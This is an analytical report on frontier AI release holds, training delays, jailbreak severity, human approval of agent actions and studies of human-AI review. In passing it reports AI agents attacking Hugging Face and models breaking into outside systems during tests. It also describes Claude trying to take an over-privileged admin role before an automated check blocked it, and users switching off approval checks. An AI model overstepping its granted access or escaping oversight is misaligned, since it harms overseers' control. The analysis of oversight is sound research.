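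The launch was disrupted despite thorough testing. The US government, the UK's AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no frontier developer could release any model. The company does support giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent process.

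Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers help the testers. It presented this as an extension of nearly two years of work with CAISI and other agencies.

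### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only for vetted partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models because of a letter that took effect the same day.

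The voluntary framework under the executive order was due on 1 August, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether participating developers can share models with other governments. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

The events of June make that description plausible. No law requires permission to release a model, but a developer that skips the review may fear that the government will act against the model later. A review can take 30 days, longer than the 19 days that Fable 5's users lost to the June order, but it can overlap with the developer's own tests. The order took away a product that people were already using, and nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last. Avoiding that uncertainty may be worth a month's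 wait. By late October, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* described two unreleased models, Wonder and Argon, as still in their evaluation periods, as if this were now a normal stage of a launch.

A formal licence would at least come with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Under the current arrangement, developers bear some of the burden of licensing without those protections. But they keep the legal right to release a model, which matters if the government asks for something unreasonable.

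If the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, a US review could replace a British one instead of adding to it, which would reduce how much testing a model gets. Anthropic bypassed AISI with Mythos 5.1 but let it test the next model, Mythos 5.2, before release, so whatever the obstacle was, it was temporary.

### Delays before training

Companies also paused work on models that were far from release. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and some riskier kinds of training after four of its models got into outside computer systems during a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary measures were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders can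 verify and that companies use to put preventative controls in place.

In October, in its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public), Anthropic disclosed a longer delay. It had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, training a frontier model can take weeks or months.

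On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as part of a wider plan and called for slowing down enough to build AI safely, though he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and later still if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no particular incident led to the decision, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

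Anthropic also paused the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

These steps work differently from a hold on a finished model. If pretraining starts six weeks late and every later stage takes as long as planned, the model comes out six weeks late. But a company under pressure could recover some of that time by shortening the final tests, which would defeat much of the purpose. The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how often new models come out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. At that pace, researchers would lack the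 newest model for a little under a third of the time, though they could still use the previous one. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would often get a model only after its successor had come out.

### The companies' accounts of the cost

No developer has published a figure for what it lost through these delays. In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. In his November essay, he claimed more broadly that the company has often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its lead. He argues that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

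In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and delay revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on an earlier draft, in which Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, that staying at the frontier requires a continuous series of releases, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

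Each of these statements has its own bias. A prospectus lists anything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over omitted risks. Someone writing an essay about responsibility has a reason to stress sacrifice. thezvi, however, thinks Anthropic played down in its S-1 how much it would pay for safety. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is not clear evidence either way.

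Tech Trenches mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that a delay took place. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, and it also decides which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

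The objection is stronger for some of the year's cases than for others. Anyone could see Fable 5 disappear in June. The Mythos hold was visible from April, but the only evidence for its first two months is Amodei's word. A change to an internal training schedule is the hardest to check, but METR's staff inside Anthropic could confirm the planned date before a delay begins and look at the records of which jobs used a new model during the 14 days.

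### What the law requires before release

None of the main laws on frontier models would have required Anthropic to hold Mythos for four months. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | What the developer must do by release | Minimum wait | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks | None | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
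| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments | None | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | None | None, but fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | None; voluntary access of up to 30 days | None under the order itself |

Whether the three laws cover a model depends partly on how much computation was used to train it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and the threshold in the two state laws is $10^{26}$. Developers can tell from their own records whether a model crosses these thresholds, but they can't do this with the classified benchmark. However, computation is a cruder measure of danger than a test of what the model can do.

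The EU requires the most, because it makes evaluation mandatory. California lets developers choose their tests but requires them to publish what they did. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

Amodei now proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, with a power to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. thezvi supports testing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that it would be backed by effective enforcement. The major developers already test before release, so a law adds little unless somebody can act on a bad result.

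A draft bill that leaked in October, which Anthropic had promoted in Congress, set a much higher threshold for halting a model. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt one, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is accurate, the jailbreak would have fallen far short of that threshold.

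### The missing comparison

There is no direct evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in February, but the closest comparison is the launch of GPT-5.5. According to the research group Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out in June that GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that the hold was longer than necessary. But OpenAI's safeguards may have kept attackers from using the model's full capabilities, and Glasswing's partners may already have fixed the most important flaws.

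Withdrawing Fable 5 under the June order could not have kept the ability described in the Amazon report from attackers, because other models with that ability stayed online for all 19 days. It is unknown whether anyone would have found a worse jailbreak in that time.

The costs are just as hard to isolate. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, which thezvi considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blamed customers' dislike of several Claude models, Fable's data retention and strong competition from OpenAI. Fable 5 had returned on the first day of that quarter, so the figure reflects almost none of the sales lost during the suspension. It may reflect the loss of customers who left in June and did not come back, but nobody can tell them apart from those who left because they preferred OpenAI's product.

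The known cases are also a biased sample. A company has good reason to publicise a four-month delay for safety, but little reason to announce that a safety test postponed a launch by three days. So an average of the publicly known delays would overstate how long a typical test holds up a release.

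## Deciding which actions need human approval

Human approval uses up people's attention as well as time, so anyone who requires it has to choose which actions deserve it.

### The options

A person can approve every action, approve only the risky ones, watch the system and stop it if necessary, or check its work afterwards.

| Arrangement | What it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A few slow actions that could do serious harm and that nobody can undo | A doctor confirms each chemotherapy dose that a system proposes |
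| Approval of risky actions only | Many harmless actions with a few recognisable dangerous ones among them | An agent edits code freely but asks before it changes the customer database |
| Watching, with power to stop | Continuous work in which harm builds up slowly | A supervisor watches a robot sort parcels |
| Review afterwards | Frequent, low-stakes actions that people can undo | A spam filter moves messages to a folder that the user can search |

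If people can easily undo an action, they lose little by finding a mistake later. Otherwise, someone or something has to catch the mistake beforehand, and the stakes determine how much checking is worthwhile. For example, few people would want to approve every meeting time in an e-mail, even though they can't unsend one that is wrong.

The faster an AI agent acts, the less a human supervisor can prevent. If an agent deletes 20 files a second and its supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice and press "stop", it will have deleted 300 files. When fast actions are also irreversible and dangerous, the operator has to slow the system down, set an automatic limit or forbid the action.

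Making an action reversible often takes less work than having people approve it. A bank can hold large transfers for an hour before sending them, and a company can back up everything an agent can delete. Programmers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains its mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

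Small actions can add up. A shop might let its chatbot refund up to $50 without approval, but a thousand mistaken refunds could cost it $50,000, so it also needs a daily cap on refunds.

### What approval does to speed

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions at 6 seconds each, 10 minutes in all. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the job takes 60 minutes. If the person approves only one in ten, it takes 15. In general, if an agent takes $n$ actions of $a$ seconds each, and a share $f$ of them need $r$ seconds of review, the total time is

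$$T = n\,(a + f r)$$

A faster model reduces only $a$. The table gives the length of the same job in minutes.

| Actions that need approval | Today's agent | Agent ten times as fast | Infinitely fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 51 | 50 |
| One in ten | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| None | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring human approval for one action in ten makes the job take 1.5 times as long with today's agent and six times as long with the faster one. The same rule therefore causes a proportionally larger delay as models get faster.

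These figures assume that the reviewer is always ready. If each of the ten requests waits 10 minutes for someone to notice it, the job takes 100 minutes longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* criticizes approving every step because users can't start a large task and walk away. The agent could reduce the waiting to 10 minutes by asking for all ten approvals together, but only if it knows in advance what it will need to do.

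### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company reported in March. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users evidently read the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, since they rejected 39% of them, though people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

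Many users also reduced the number of approval requests. By June, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that allows every Python program also allows one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

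Experience makes people more willing to let the agent work alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February, in which new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so many of them had moved from approving each action to watching the agent work and interrupting it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, attributes the shift partly to growing trust and partly to users adjusting a cautious default setting to suit their preferences.

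In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team plans. A separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

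Unlike a list of forbidden commands, the check can take context into account. The same command can send code to a team's private repository or publish it publicly, so the check looks at the destination. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check blocked this because the role gave far more access than requested.

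Anthropic reports that auto mode is also safer than the manual approvals it replaced. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model did the grading, and users mostly chose their own mode, so differences between users and tasks may explain part of the gap. The company gains when customers let its product run for longer, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

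### When an approval is worth its cost

That advice makes sense if reviewers see few requests and each one could prevent a large loss. The stopping rule for tests carries over. If $p$ is the chance that an action is harmful, $c$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, $H$ the harm avoided and $k$ the cost of the review, approval is worthwhile when

$$p \times c \times H > k$$

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and each review takes a programmer 30 seconds, which costs 50 cents. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, requiring approval saves money when a harmful action would cost more than $10,000. In an Anthropic experiment, hired testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would raise that threshold to about $37,000. After 50 or more requests, they caught about 5%, which would raise it to $100,000. If fatigue caused that decline, unnecessary requests make reviewers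 less likely to catch harmful actions later.

The cost $k$ is lower where people already take part in the work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise finds that AI is automating parts of AI research but humans remain involved. People can stay involved even when AI writes most of the code. In April, The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reported that human developers reviewed the AI-generated code.

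Requiring a person to take part in every code change would therefore have little effect on most of DeepMind's work. It would mainly add labour to the other 12%, and the added labour would grow as that share grew. Requiring a person to check every finished change would add more work, because someone who steers an agent at the start may not look closely at the result. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

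Agents also need much more help with some tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involve launching one. Launching a run also ties up expensive computers, while monitoring is mostly reading. A company could reasonably require approval before a launch and review the monitoring afterwards.

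Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, argues that people need not be involved in every task if they have enough points of control across the whole process. He thinks it is good that this makes people a bottleneck, and that regulators should concentrate on processes in which AI improves itself without any such points. The wait that Amodei proposes before new models help build their successors would be one such point of control.

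### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law leaves most of the choice between forms of oversight to companies. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or mark exams. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to:

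- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't require a bank to have someone approve every loan decision, though EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated loan decisions.

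Article 14 requires advance human confirmation in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If two people check a match at the same time and each takes five minutes, the checks take ten minutes of staff time but delay the decision by only five. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

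The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the article's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, a buyer who wants these protections can write them into the contract.

A buyer can also use a contract to set limits that the law leaves out, such as a maximum of 100 job applications per overseer per day. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases one person oversees. If an employer gave a trained overseer a stop button and 5,000 applications a day, a regulator would have to argue that this was not "effective" oversight.

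### Military targeting

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, where a mistaken approval can kill people. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one person to do properly, but many people can share the work. If each target needs 30 minutes from one reviewer, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. If each target needs two hours from each of two people, the military needs 500 reviewers working the same shift. A large military could supply that many people, so the pace alone does not prove that the review was superficial. An investigator would also need to know how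 many people reviewed the targets and how long they took.

Officers can also approve targets before a war begins. This relieves the time pressure, but the information they relied on may be out of date by the time of the strike.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

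Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can work as designed on outdated data, and an officer can make the final decision while relying too heavily on the software. If the intelligence was outdated, more time for review would have helped only if reviewers had checked newer evidence, such as a recent satellite image. If commanders ignored warnings, the failure lay partly in who had the power to cancel the strike. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how much responsibility belongs to the software, the data or the people who approved the strike.

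### Signs that approval has become a formality

A near-total approval rate is a reason to check whether reviewers are reading the requests, but it doesn't prove that they aren't. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves every request without reading it approves 100%. An organisation can tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that triggers nothing if approved, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

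Review times are even easier to collect. People read about 250 words a minute, so someone who approves a 500-word change after ten seconds has not read it. Review times also fall as reviewers gain skill. The decline becomes worrying when reviews take less time than reading the request would, or when reviewers start missing more of the fakes.

Reviewers often spend less time on each job as their queue grows. A reviewer who needs five minutes per job can handle 12 an hour. If agents send 15 an hour, the queue grows by three jobs an hour, and faster if more agents are added. At the end of an eight-hour day, 24 jobs are waiting, and the reviewer has to stay two hours late, skim or leave them for tomorrow.

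This load can grow quickly, as it has on the code-hosting service GitHub. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that agents started 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in March 2026 and over 40% in September. The September total of 110 million was about six times March's. Yet projects accepted 83% of agents' proposals within two weeks in February and 90% in September, while the rate for other proposals stayed at about 86%. The rise may be because agents are writing better code or because reviewers are checking it less strictly.

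Later corrections can help distinguish these explanations. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that in the four weeks after Google introduced its Argon coding agent, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed about a third fewer. That is encouraging, although some mistakes take longer than four weeks to appear.

Even a careful reviewer adds little safety without the power to refuse. Some workplaces discourage refusals by requiring a written justification for each one, while an approval takes a single click. Others count the delay from a refusal against the reviewer's targets. An auditor can check what happened after the last ten refusals. If managers reversed most of them without new information, the organisation should either make reviewers' refusals binding or replace the approval step with an automatic limit.

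## Checking whether human review improves decisions

Reviewers can wrongly refuse an agent's request for permission. The earlier rule for approvals left out these mistakes because they usually only cause a delay. But when an AI system diagnoses patients or assesses benefit claims, a reviewer who overturns a correct answer introduces an error.

### The condition for review to help

Suppose that the AI gives a wrong answer in a share $p$ of cases. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and wrongly overturns a share $w$ of the correct ones. Review reduces the number of errors when

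$$p \times c > (1-p) \times w$$

The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases if the reviewer corrects 60% of wrong answers and overturns 5% of correct ones.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 800 fewer errors |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 150 fewer errors |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 175 more errors |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 435 more errors |

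A more accurate model leaves the reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change. Once the AI's error rate falls below $w/(c+w)$, or 7.7% for this reviewer, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. For review to reduce errors, $c$ must be more than four times $w$ when the AI's error rate is 20%, and more than 99 times $w$ when it is 1%.

The comparison changes if some errors do more harm than others. If each of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer, this reviewer is worth having even when the AI's error rate is 1%, because correcting 60 errors prevents more harm than wrongly overturning 495 answers causes.

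As an AI model improves, reviewers may overturn fewer correct answers, but they also have less reason to check carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who tries to minimise total working time, including the time other people later spend on errors that got through. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with it if it gets through. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, but only 50 seconds if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better AI model saves time without making the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the AI model's own error rate falls below 0.85%, and at that point checking is no longer worth the time. The calculation leaves out correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, which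 would make checking even less worthwhile.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

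People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list. They seemed to do better on creative tasks, such as writing, but only 34 results covered those and the gain could be due to chance.

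One experiment in the collection gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, people must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers about the reviews and corrected at least 63% of its wrong answers about the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

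Most of those experiments used older systems that only classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the difference is not evidence that combinations are getting worse. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong.

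In the newer data, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, but it fits the formula, because a person who does the parts that the AI does badly has more errors to prevent.

The right comparison depends on what would happen without the rule. If a hospital would otherwise let the AI decide alone, the reviewer has to improve on the AI's decisions. If it would otherwise use no AI, the reviewer and the AI together only have to outperform its doctors working alone, which they usually do.

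### Radiologists with an AI second opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 former patients. Each radiologist worked with only the X-ray, with the X-ray and the AI's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

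The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the condition, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

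The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own. If a radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and the AI flags the same shadow, the two findings are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate who should read each X-ray for one group of lung conditions. The best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction, and it rarely used both. The AI should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, but radiologists should take part in about half if it cost a great deal. The version of the policy that minimized the cost of mistakes also saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a human reading costs.

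Nobody has tried this policy on the patients. The AI dates from 2019, so a current system would probably handle a larger share of cases. The specialists had seen the clinical history when they set the standard, which put the AI at a disadvantage. But the result is still evidence against a rule that sends every case to an AI-assisted doctor.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, tested a different division of labour on actual patients. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard double reading or to screening in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the AI cut the radiologists'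 reading by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

With fewer readings, radiologists might have missed more cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

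| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided that the new method would count as no worse if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, though Lund University and ecancer both present the 12% as a reduction.

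Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also mean treating some women for cancers that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these possibilities.

The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for removing radiologists altogether. It is better evidence than most for reducing their role, because the researchers followed the women for long enough to count the cancers that screening missed. Without a similar count of missed errors, an organisation can measure the hours it saves but cannot tell whether the work has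 become less safe.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, affects even trained reviewers. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, these doctors scored 73.3% on average, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice.

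Automation bias may explain only part of the gap. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from correct advice helping the doctors who received it.

Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, derived from three other models. These doctors scored significantly higher than the others. General advice to be more sceptical is less promising, because it may raise $w$ as well as $c$. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment already gave the AI too little weight.

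Reviewers also lose attention, which may be why the hired testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. They may not notice the lapse. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A better display doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people faster and more confident at finding an agent's errors, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

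Over time, reviewers can lose the skill they need to judge the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. An employer that expects its staff to take over when the AI fails should still have them do some cases unaided.

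### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can do harm even when reviewers try their best. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The presence of a reviewer still reassures courts and the public, so a government can adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

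Green uses court and police cases to illustrate this. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using a proprietary risk score in sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done poor work, but the procedure was also at fault because it depended on them to catch the software's mistakes.

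The main reply is that people contribute things an accuracy score doesn't measure. A court can question an official about a decision and punish negligence. Someone who has lost a benefit can explain to a person that a missing payslip was the employer's fault. People may also know something the system doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had the clinical history.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which the human member of the team detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by a group of AI agents. Those shares are low, but the agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The human also made mistakes, once saying that the team had collected no data when the files were already on disk.

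Appeals are a particularly good use of reviewers. People mostly appeal against decisions they believe are wrong, so the error rate $p$ is probably higher among appeals than among all decisions. They also often bring new evidence, which raises $c$. But an appeal system misses mistakes in people's favour and mistakes that affect people who don't know they can appeal.

Green's argument is strongest where the reviewer has little time and no evidence beyond the AI's output. Such a reviewer can take the blame for a bad decision but can do little to prevent it. Green wants to keep human judgement in government. Before adopting an algorithm, he argues, agencies should show that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval.

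### How to test a review arrangement

Suppose a city council wants its staff to review an AI system's decisions on housing benefit. It first needs a sample of cases with reliable answers. Experienced caseworkers can provide those answers by deciding old cases without seeing the AI's decisions. The council can then randomly assign similar cases to the AI alone, to staff alone, or to staff reviewing the AI's decisions. Auditors shouldn't know which arrangement produced each decision they check.

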